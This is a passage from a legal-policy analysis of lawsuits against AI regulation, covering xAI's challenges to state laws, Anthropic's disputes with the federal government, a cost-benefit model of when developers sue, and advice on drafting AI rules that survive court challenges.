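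Lawyers disagree about when it is due. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) puts the deadline at 11 June 2026, 28 days after the new law was signed. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts 28 days from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking, which is still unfinished. The order, as quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), supports the second reading because it counts from "final adoption of rulemaking".

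If Colorado adopts its rules at the end of December, xAI could wait until late January to file. If the judge then took five to nine weeks, roughly the range in xAI's other two cases, the ruling would come in March or early April, and enforcement could begin two weeks later. The state would lose about three months of enforcement and could never penalize companies for what they did in that time.

It is less clear who benefits. Cooper and colleagues describe Weiser as promising not to enforce the law against xAI, while other firms read the order as protecting everyone. Business groups do not seem to be relying on the broader reading. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Weiser in October asking for at least twelve months' grace after the final rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), which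 would matter less if the order already covered the Chamber's members. The suit may also shrink before any of this happens, because EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that removing the discrimination provisions may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

California made a similar promise about its net neutrality law in 2018 and lost 27 months of enforcement. A state that wants time to amend a law can postpone its start date by statute, as Colorado did in 2025, without making enforcement of the next law wait on a court.

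### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law, signed on 7 May 2026, bans AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. Lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, claiming that the ban restricted speech based on its content and covered too much lawful expression.

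X.AI asked for emergency relief on 29 July. Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction for the same reason. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state.

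Nobody disputed that delaying Minnesota's ban would hurt people, an advantage the FDA lacked in the litigation over its cigarette warnings. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days after xAI added a new editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Judge Frank decided the question of harm without considering who was likely to win.

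That limits what we can infer about the law itself from Minnesota's victory. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Frank called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. A company can easily avoid the mistake that hurt xAI most by suing as soon as a law or rule comes out, as the challengers of the 2020 cigarette warnings and the credit-card late-fee rule did. xAI has appealed to the Eighth Circuit. Minnesota can impose fines in the meantime, and xAI told the court that it would suspend features in the state to avoid them.

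### Why social media companies have won more often

A California law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-made content about candidates around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a fake Kamala Harris voice, challenged the state's new deepfake laws in September 2024, and X Corp. sued that November. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez held that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, without deciding whether it also violated the First Amendment. Later that month he struck down a companion law against deceptive election content on free-speech grounds.

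Some AI laws deserve to lose in court, and these ones gave platforms and satirists good reason to worry about political speech. The case is a weak precedent for AI developers, however, because Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's content, and courts have not settled whether it covers what a company's own model generates. Section 230 would not help developers challenge a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. The Ninth Circuit was still receiving briefs on California's appeal in March 2026.

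NetChoice, the internet companies' association, has a much longer record against state laws, mostly in cases about content moderation or children's use of social media. By 2024 it had won nine injunctions in ten suits, but that count now overstates its success, partly because the Supreme Court made it harder that July to challenge an entire law at once. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the justices sent the cases over Florida's and Texas's moderation laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws applied to.

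During 2025 NetChoice still won most of its cases before trial judges. They permanently struck down laws restricting minors' access to social media in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana, and temporarily blocked one in Georgia. But it had trouble keeping its wins, and sometimes did not get one:

| State | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | A judge refused to block the law in June because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm |
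| Mississippi | NetChoice won an injunction, the Fifth Circuit suspended it, and the Supreme Court declined in August to restore it |
| California | The Ninth Circuit left most of a law on addictive feeds in force in September |
| Florida | NetChoice won an injunction in June, and the Eleventh Circuit suspended it in November |

At the end of 2025, at least four states could enforce laws that NetChoice had asked a court to block. In the Mississippi case, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it. Together with Frank's ruling in Minnesota, this suggests that a state can sometimes keep a doubtful law in force by showing what the public would lose without it. *Ohio v. EPA* points the other way, so a state should not count on this argument succeeding.

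NetChoice and xAI have had different results partly because they challenged different kinds of laws. A law that stops teenagers from opening accounts restricts what they can read and say, so judges review it strictly. Most laws aimed at AI developers instead require them to disclose facts or take precautions. NetChoice's record is therefore more useful for predicting how courts would treat a ban on certain AI outputs than how they would treat SB 53.

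### The frontier laws nobody has sued over

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January, so the lack of lawsuits against it is a real sign of acceptance. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which weakens any property claim against it like the one xAI brought against the training-data law.

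The lack of a lawsuit over New York's RAISE Act means less, because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. xAI sued California three days before its law took effect and Minnesota five days before. A suit against New York in the last week of December 2026 would fit that pattern, although the Minnesota ruling has made waiting riskier.

After the EU published the AI Act in 2024, companies had only a few months to ask its courts to annul the law. Developers can still contest European Commission decisions against them. But the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only in August 2026, so companies have had little to contest.

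Almost every suit by a frontier developer against a state AI law has come from xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the training-data law that xAI challenged. This fits Parrillo's account of industries that avoid suing because customers need to trust the product, but there are other explanations. Companies that expect to be regulated may prefer mild disclosure laws to whatever would replace them. Google and Meta are members of NetChoice and can sue through it without putting their own names on a case. And any developer can wait while xAI pays for the litigation, since an appeals court ruling for xAI would also help its competitors.

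One company is enough to test a law, though its choices are a poor basis for predicting what the industry will do. Sokhansanj thinks xAI is aiming its speech arguments mainly at the appeals courts, and perhaps the Supreme Court, where a win would change the law for everyone. If so, xAI's early losses in the trial courts matter less than they seem to, as long as it reaches judges who can narrow the lenient test for disclosures.

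### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic has also sued the government, but over an action aimed at the company itself. It had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling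 still stood in mid-November.

These suits should not be counted as attacks on AI regulation, because the designations set no safety standard for the industry and Anthropic was defending the limits it wanted to place on the use of its own product. A government that can punish a developer for its views could also use safety rules to do so, which is a good reason to keep court review of those rules. The suits also show that a developer which has accepted state disclosure laws will sue the government, even when the government is its customer, if a government decision threatens its business.

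## Working out whether a lawsuit would pay for an AI developer

Before suing over a rule, a developer will probably compare what a court block would save with what the case would cost. A short formula makes that comparison:

expected gain = p × T × c − L

Here p is the chance that a court blocks the rule while the case runs, T is the length of the block in months, c is the rule's monthly cost to the company, and L is the company's legal bill.

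The term c includes only the costs the company would avoid if a court blocked the rule. Power companies that had installed their mercury-control equipment by 2015 had little left to save. A developer that already pays outside testers would save nothing if a court suspended a requirement to hire them. T includes only the months in which the rule would otherwise have applied.

### Two illustrative examples

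These examples use invented figures. Both assume a legal bill of $5 million and a 20 percent chance (p = 0.2) of a 12-month block.

If a disclosure rule costs a developer $2 million a month, the expected saving from a suit is 0.2 × 12 × $2 million, or $4.8 million. After the $5 million legal bill, the company expects to lose $0.2 million. If a rule instead requires outside testing before each release and costs $25 million a month, mostly because models reach customers later, the expected saving is $60 million, and the company expects to gain $55 million after the same legal bill.

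A suit breaks even when the chance of a block equals L / (T × c). This is about 21 percent for the disclosure rule and less than 2 percent for the testing rule. A company could fail to get a block in 49 out of 50 suits like the one against the testing rule and still come out slightly ahead.

The value of p is hard to estimate because studies of litigation rates count final results, not blocks. Courts ruled at least partly against about half of the challenged major rules that reached a court opinion. Blocks should be rarer, since a challenger must also prove irreparable harm early in the case. Courts refused both of xAI's contested requests, but NetChoice won nine injunctions in its first ten suits, mostly against laws that restricted speech.

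| Chance of a block | Where it might apply | Gain, disclosure rule | Gain, testing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | A modest duty that a statute states clearly | −$3.8 million | +$10 million |
| 20 percent | The examples above | −$0.2 million | +$55 million |
| 50 percent | A federal rule on doubtful authority, before a sympathetic court | +$7 million | +$145 million |
| 90 percent | A ban on lawful speech | +$16.6 million | +$265 million |

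The testing suit pays in every row. The disclosure suit would also pay if the legal bill were smaller, and $5 million is a high estimate, given that California settled X Corp.'s claim for legal fees for $345,576. With a bill of $1 million, the disclosure suit in the first example would gain the developer $3.8 million. The formula alone implies that developers should sue over almost any rule that costs them money. Most have not, so the factors it leaves out must matter a great deal.

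### What the formula leaves out

It leaves out the value of winning the case outright. If a disclosure rule would otherwise cost $2 million a month for five more years, a 10 percent chance of cancelling it for good is worth $12 million, more than twice the legal bill.

The precedent set by a lawsuit can help or hurt developers. If xAI wins its training-data appeal, every developer would benefit, but a loss would make other states more confident in copying the law.

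Reputation is probably worth more than the money in either example. The $55 million gain from the testing suit equals about seven hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the suit drove away customers who bring in a thousandth of the company's annual revenue, the company would lose more than $55 million in a year. A company that sells its models to banks and hospitals partly on their safety has to consider how a suit against safety testing would look to those customers.

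Relations with the regulator matter most when the same officials will judge the company's next model. A developer that sues to release one model a few weeks sooner might face a similar delay on the next.

### Why delay may be worth more in AI than in tobacco

A cigarette company sells much the same products every year, so the picture warnings will cover the same brands whenever they take effect. The company's gain from delay is the sales it makes in the meantime. Many AI duties, by contrast, apply when a model is released. If a court has blocked a testing rule when a model comes out, the developer never has to test that model before release, even if the rule later survives in court.

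For such a rule, c is the cost per release multiplied by the number of releases per month. The $25 million in the second example could come from testing that costs $75 million per model, with a new model every three months. A one-year block would then let the company skip four rounds of testing.

Releases in 2026 have come at least that quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 Sol by 26 June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An Anthropic Mythos model was worrying officials by April, and the company launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 around 9 June. xAI's suit over the training-data law had lasted eleven months by late November without a ruling on appeal. A court order blocking a rule for that long would have covered every OpenAI release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

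Sales are also growing much faster than cases move, so when a rule delays sales, each month of delay costs the developer more than the last. Wilf-Townsend notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the *New York Times* copyright case went from a dispute over Microsoft's output logs to one over an expert's deposition.

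By a rough calculation, $25 million a month could be too low for a testing rule. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Suppose a law made a 30-day wait compulsory. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If each new model raised that by 5 percent, a month's wait would cost about $280 million per release, or more than $90 million a month with a release every three months. This overstates the loss, because it counts revenue rather than profit and some of those sales would only be delayed. Rivals under the same law would also have to wait.

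### A halted model reverses the incentive

Delay helps a developer only while its model is on sale. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered its foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for everyone.

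Anthropic complied but objected publicly. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, but the company believed it involved a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration, the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Three days after the order, Anthropic was in talks at the Commerce Department (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

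The halt lasted less than three weeks. Judges took 39 and 65 days to rule on xAI's contested requests for preliminary injunctions, so a ruling on an ordinary request would probably have come too late to help. A court can issue an emergency order within days, but the legal grounds for one were narrow. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which would have left Anthropic mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that the government's order went beyond the statute.

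Easier access to a court would have been useful in this case. A company that has to withdraw its main product without being told why has a fair complaint, whether or not the government's concern is justified.

### Whom the rule protects

Parrillo found that companies rarely sue when they have a close, continuing relationship with the regulator and the rule also serves their commercial interest. Frontier developers now have something like that relationship with the federal government. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers who tried to break its safeguards. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. Developers have much weaker relationships with the states. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives incident reports but does not decide whether a model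 may go on sale.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the rule. Customers can switch to another chatbot if one leaks their data or gives them dangerous advice, so developers already have reason to do most of what a rule protecting users requires. Two of xAI's three suits challenged rules that mainly protect people other than users. Minnesota's ban protects the people in the pictures, and Colorado's original law protected applicants for jobs and loans, who usually did not choose the system that judged them. California's training-data law could help both groups, because its summaries could let customers compare models and let authors check whether a developer had used their work.

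Rules against catastrophic harm look more like pollution rules. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, most of the victims will have had no dealings with its developer, just as the people who breathe a power plant's smoke may not be its customers. Power companies often sue the EPA. If the comparison holds, developers will start to sue over catastrophic-risk rules once complying costs them enough.

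Public fear of accidents helps to keep nuclear power operators out of court, which is a reason to doubt that a lawsuit would pay for an AI developer. Many people fear AI too. A poll published by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. A disaster at one developer could also bring restrictions on all of them.

But AI developers have had no accident like the nuclear industry's Three Mile Island, and their sales are growing despite the fear. For now, the pollution comparison fits catastrophic-risk rules better, though a serious accident could change that quickly.

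A company can usually protect its reputation by suing through a trade association. Parrillo's interviewees explained that this protection weakens if the government challenges the association's right to sue, because the association then has to identify members that the rule harms. A frontier AI rule applies to so few companies that naming even one would reveal much about who is behind the lawsuit.

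### Rating four kinds of rule

The ratings below are judgements. Legal exposure means how good a challenger's arguments would be, and gain from delay is roughly T × c.

| Kind of rule | Exposure as a state law | Exposure as a federal rule | Exposure in the EU | Gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Reporting incidents to a regulator | Low | Low | Low | Low, except after a bad incident |
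| Outside testing before release | Medium | Medium with a clear statute, high without one | Low | High |
| Power to halt a release | Medium to high | Medium with a clear statute, high without one | Medium | High before the power is used, none for a model already halted |

Publishing a safety framework costs little for a company that has already written one, but a requirement to publish it is open to a compelled-speech claim. Requirements to report incidents are easier to defend in court because the reports are mostly factual and go to the government. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53 also keeps trade secrets out of the state's public reports. A company has the strongest incentive to resist reporting when it has just had an incident it wants to keep quiet.

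A developer could argue that a state that sets conditions for releasing a model is regulating commerce in the whole country. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on how pigs must be raised, even in other states, if their pork is to be sold in California. xAI's plan to suspend some features in Minnesota also shows that a company can sometimes withdraw a service from one state, though it cannot do so with a model that anyone can download.

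A developer might also argue that a halt is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which courts rarely allow. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether that reasoning extends to an AI model's weights.

### State, federal and EU rules

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company that blocked one of them would save very little, because it would still have to prepare similar documents for the other two. To avoid the whole cost, it would have to win in three federal circuits. In the disclosure example, even if one win guaranteed the other two, paying for three lawsuits would increase the loss from $0.2 million to $10.2 million.

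A single court ruling can free a company from a federal rule in every state, so a successful challenge to a federal rule is worth more than one to a state rule. There is currently little to challenge. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it, and participation is voluntary (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A company that sued would first have to persuade a judge that the voluntary arrangement was really an order, while still needing the government's approval for its next model.

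Congress may replace this with something companies can challenge. Three bills under discussion in early December 2026 would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal standards.
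- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Any of them would largely remove the argument that Congress never gave the agency the power to block a model. Companies could still challenge how the agency used that power.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers can challenge such a decision in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Judges can do so if the harm would be serious and irreparable, but they seldom accept that financial loss is irreparable. American judges often do. The chance of a suspension should therefore be much lower in Europe, and the decision would have to be very costly to the company for a suit to be worthwhile for the delay alone.

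### Why most developers may stay out of court

Some developers have supported the rules they would be challenging in a lawsuit. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI could still challenge how an agency implemented such rules, but government lawyers would cite its request against it.

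Developers also want one national rule in place of many state ones, and Congress can give them that in a single law. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). While such a law seemed possible, lobbying offered developers more than a suit against one state, without the risk of a bad precedent.

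Congress is becoming less likely to override stronger state laws. None of the three December bills would do so, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If Congress passes one of them, developers that dislike a state law will lose their main alternative to suing.

Fear of a bad ruling is another reason to wait. If an appeals court held that the lenient test for factual disclosures covers safety frameworks, other states could copy SB 53 with little risk. A developer that expects to lose on this point is better off if no court rules on it, and one that expects to win can let xAI pay to litigate it.

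Developers have also found it easier to negotiate. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, though there is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A developer can abandon a voluntary pledge without a court's permission. But once it has hired auditors, a law that requires them adds less to its costs, so it has less to gain from blocking that law.

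These reasons apply least to xAI. It signed the same commitment, but it has sued three states and seems willing to accept the publicity. Even so, it has not challenged SB 53 in the eleven months since the law took effect.

### An estimate

There is about a 35 percent chance that a frontier developer sues in its own name by the end of 2027 to block the California, New York or Illinois frontier law. Without xAI, the chance would be about 5 percent. If a developer does sue, there is perhaps a one in five chance that a court blocks the law's main duties for six months or longer. The chance that such a suit seriously delays one of these laws is therefore about 7 percent.

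A binding rule that requires outside testing and lets a regulator stop a release would be much more likely to be challenged in court. If the United States adopts one, the chance that a developer or trade association sues within a year is about 60 percent if the rule rests on a new statute and about 80 percent if an agency relies on an old one. These figures are judgements based on a handful of AI cases and the records of other industries, and either could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

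A broad Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI in its challenge to the training-data law would change the first estimate most. It could raise the chance of a suit over the state frontier laws above 60 percent and make a court block more likely than not in the western states. A federal law that left those state laws in force would raise the first estimate by less. A major accident would probably lower both estimates, because a developer seen fighting safety rules afterwards would risk far more than its legal bill.

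## Drafting a rule that survives a challenge and applies while the case runs

Drafters largely decide what a company could gain by suing over a rule. Their wording affects how likely a court is to block the rule, and their timetable affects how much a block would save the company. The FDA, the FCC and the SEC all lost cases on points that better drafting would have avoided. But the safest wording often demands less of the company, so a careful drafter can weaken a rule too much.

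### Statute or agency rule

A legislature can write a duty into the statute or tell an agency to work out the details. If the duty is in the statute, challengers can't use two common arguments against agency rules, that the agency lacked authority and that it explained itself badly. The argument about authority has been stronger since 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

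An agency still has discretion if the statute plainly grants it. The Supreme Court (2024) said that Congress may tell an agency to define a particular term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate within a flexible limit such as what is "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within those bounds and gave good reasons. One of the Court's examples, a nuclear safety statute, resembles an AI incident law. It requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase.

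Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, sorted 91 rulings from the fourteen months after the *Loper* decision by how the judges reached their answer. A win here means the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, though a few of the rules in those cases failed for other reasons.

| How the judges decided | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
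| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The judges chose the best reading themselves | 49 | 27 |

Agencies won 57 percent of these cases, compared with more than 70 percent in studies from the years of deference. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) replies that the decision was meant to lower the rate. The differences between the rows matter more to a drafter, although they probably exaggerate how much wording matters, because judges can call a term flexible or clear depending on whether they agree with the agency. Still, 16 wins in 18 cases are a good reason to spell out the agency's discretion. An expert quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* says a general power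 to make rules is not enough.

Detailed statutes go out of date quickly in AI. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Developers keep learning to train better models with less computing, so a fixed number can miss important models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. An agency that updates a detailed statute on its own invites a lawsuit, as the FDA did when it replaced Congress's nine cigarette warnings with eleven.

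The statute itself can sensibly say who must do what, how large the penalties are and whether the agency may halt a release. It can then expressly let the agency define "frontier model" and "critical safety incident" and adjust the computing threshold within stated limits. But flexible wording also creates duties for the agency. Congress had told the EPA to regulate mercury only if that was "appropriate and necessary", and the agency lost in court because it had not considered cost when making that decision.

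*Loper Bright* interprets the federal APA, so it does not bind state courts reading state statutes. Challengers can still borrow federal arguments. Bull found that at least 32 states have a general law on agency procedure whose section on court review is substantially identical to the federal APA's.

### Ask for facts, not judgements

A disclosure duty can fail even if the legislature wrote every word of it, because a company can claim that it compels speech. The government's best protection is the lenient *Zauderer* test, under which the cigarette warnings survived a speech claim. The required statement must be factual and uncontroversial, and it must reasonably relate to a substantial public interest. In the original case, the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs.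 Most disclosure laws survive when judges apply this test, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

Judges still disagree about whether the *Zauderer* standard covers more than misleading advertising. Broggi (2025), in *How Zauderer Wrongly Became Chevron For The First Amendment*, argues that it has become as deferential to governments as the *Chevron* doctrine, which *Loper Bright* ended. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, filed a brief against xAI in the training-data appeal, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about products.

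The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to notices about abortion. The Ninth Circuit later upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones, but it rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree about most catastrophic risks from AI too, so a state should write disclosure duties that would pass the stricter *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech as well as *Zauderer*. Oregon's law on drug-price reports passed a test of that kind in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, so the judges did not have to decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

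The same court ruled on California's two climate disclosure laws on 9 November 2026. Business groups had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only which claims would probably succeed.

| What companies had to report | How the majority classified it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy (SB 253) | Commercial speech | Intermediate | California may enforce the duty |
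| Indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers (SB 253) | Noncommercial speech | Strict | The duty probably fails; it was due to start in 2027 |
| Financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | Noncommercial speech | Strict | The court blocked the duty |

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of a company's own emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The figures were facts about the company's operations that mattered to investors, and no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* to these figures, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, but the appeals court did not decide whether it applied.

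The duty to report indirect emissions did not survive the challenge, even though it asked for numbers. A company would have to collect the data from other businesses or estimate it. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges thought neither method accurate enough, given that the state could make its own estimates or encourage voluntary reports. The climate-risk reports required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and opinions on how climate change should affect a company's plans. California's lawyers had called this information "quite similar" to what companies already tell the SEC, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026).

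An AI law can ask for either kind of information on the same subject.

| Subject | Wording that asks for a judgement | Wording that asks for a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How likely is the model to help someone build a weapon? | Which weapons-related tests did the developer run, when, and with what scores? |
| Safeguards | Are the safeguards adequate? | Which safeguards were running at release, and which written threshold triggers stronger ones? |
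| Customers | What harm could customers do with the model? | How many accounts did the developer close for weapons-related requests? |
| Incidents | Did the developer lose control of a model? | Did a model enter a computer system without its operator's permission? |

SB 53 contains both kinds of requirement. According to a California Legislature analysis, large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach certain risks. A description of an existing policy is close to a fact. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Those summaries are closer to the climate-risk reports. Sending a report to an agency instead of publishing it protects trade secrets but does not defeat the speech claim. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's demand for reports on risks to children even though the state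 would have kept them confidential.

If a rule asks only for facts, a developer that ran no tests can truthfully report none, so the rule should require the tests too. The Ninth Circuit itself pointed out that California could regulate emissions directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* explains that judges review regulation of conduct much more leniently than regulation of speech, though the line between them can be hard to draw. Compulsory tests cost developers far more than a report does, which gives developers a stronger reason to sue on other grounds.

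Judge Bernal's ruling on the training-data law, extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), suggests two more precautions. The first is to follow a broad term with specifics. He rejected the complaint that "high-level summary" was too vague, because a list of twelve topics followed it. The second is to keep lawmakers' views on contested subjects out of a disclosure law. He rejected xAI's claim that California was really targeting biased models, because the language about bias came from a union federation's argument for the bill, not from its text or a legislator. Illinois kept such views out of SB 315, which the law firm Akerman describes as giving the state no power to say which models are good or bad.

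### Evidence, and an explanation of how it was used

A legislature does not have to give reasons for a statute, but it needs evidence if a company brings a speech claim. In the climate case the judges credited studies showing that reporting reduced companies' own emissions by 7 to 8 percent. They found no such evidence for indirect emissions. They also rejected California's argument that it was preventing misleading advertising, because the record did not support it. A state that wants to defend an AI disclosure law should collect its evidence before the vote.

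An agency also has to explain its evidence. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) covers 126 economically significant federal rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalized. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of them. Trained reviewers had scored the economic analysis behind each rule from 0 to 20, and the average score was 10.7.

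Better analysis made no detectable difference by itself and helped only if the agency had explained how the analysis shaped its decision, as it had for 53 rules. For those rules, each extra point in the analysis's score was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point drop in the chance that a court would overturn part of the rule. When the analysis was very poor, scoring 5 or less, explaining its role in the decision made a loss more likely.

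This is decent support for doing the analysis well and saying how it mattered, but 23 losses are few for a statistical model with so many other factors. The measure also counts losses on any ground, including those unrelated to economics. Two other results are relevant to the choice between statute and rule. Courts overturned rules less often when Congress had set a deadline, and more often when Congress had prescribed the rule's form. Carrigan and colleagues could not explain the second result, but it is a slight reason to doubt that more statutory detail always helps.

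### Severability clauses

A severability clause provides that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest stays in force. After rejecting the duty to report indirect emissions, the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to decide whether the rest of SB 253 could survive. If not, California may also lose the reports on companies' own emissions, which were due the day after the ruling.

Even when a rule has a severability clause, judges ask whether the remaining parts can work alone and whether the lawmakers would have wanted them. The EPA had put such a clause in its 2023 ozone plan, but the majority in *Ohio v. EPA* found that it did not explain why the same limits would make sense if many states dropped out. A drafter should therefore justify each duty separately. For example, if a duty to report incidents borrows its definitions from a duty to publish risk assessments, it may fail if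 a court strikes down the publishing duty.

A law can also include a fallback in case a court strikes down part of it. When Congress passed a deficit-cutting law in 1985, it expected a legal challenge to the official it had put in charge of ordering cuts, so it included a second procedure. The Supreme Court struck down the first procedure in 1986, and the second took effect. An AI law could require developers to publish risk assessments and provide that, if a court blocks publication, they must give the regulator their test results instead.

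### The time between enactment and effect

A distant start date weakens a company's claim that it needs a court's help immediately. In November 2025, weeks before SB 261's deadline of 1 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit blocked that law during the appeal but refused to block SB 253, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). WilmerHale's *California’s Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025) suggested that SB 253's later deadline might explain the difference, though the 2026 ruling shows that the judges also thought part of SB 253 was stronger. Early notice also helps a state against a company that waits until the last week to sue, as xAI did in Minnesota.

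But a year's notice gives every developer the same twelve-month delay that a challenger might have won in court, which is long enough to release several models. A long gap can also put a rule at risk by letting an election come before companies have to comply, as happened with the 2024 carbon limits but not with the mercury rule.

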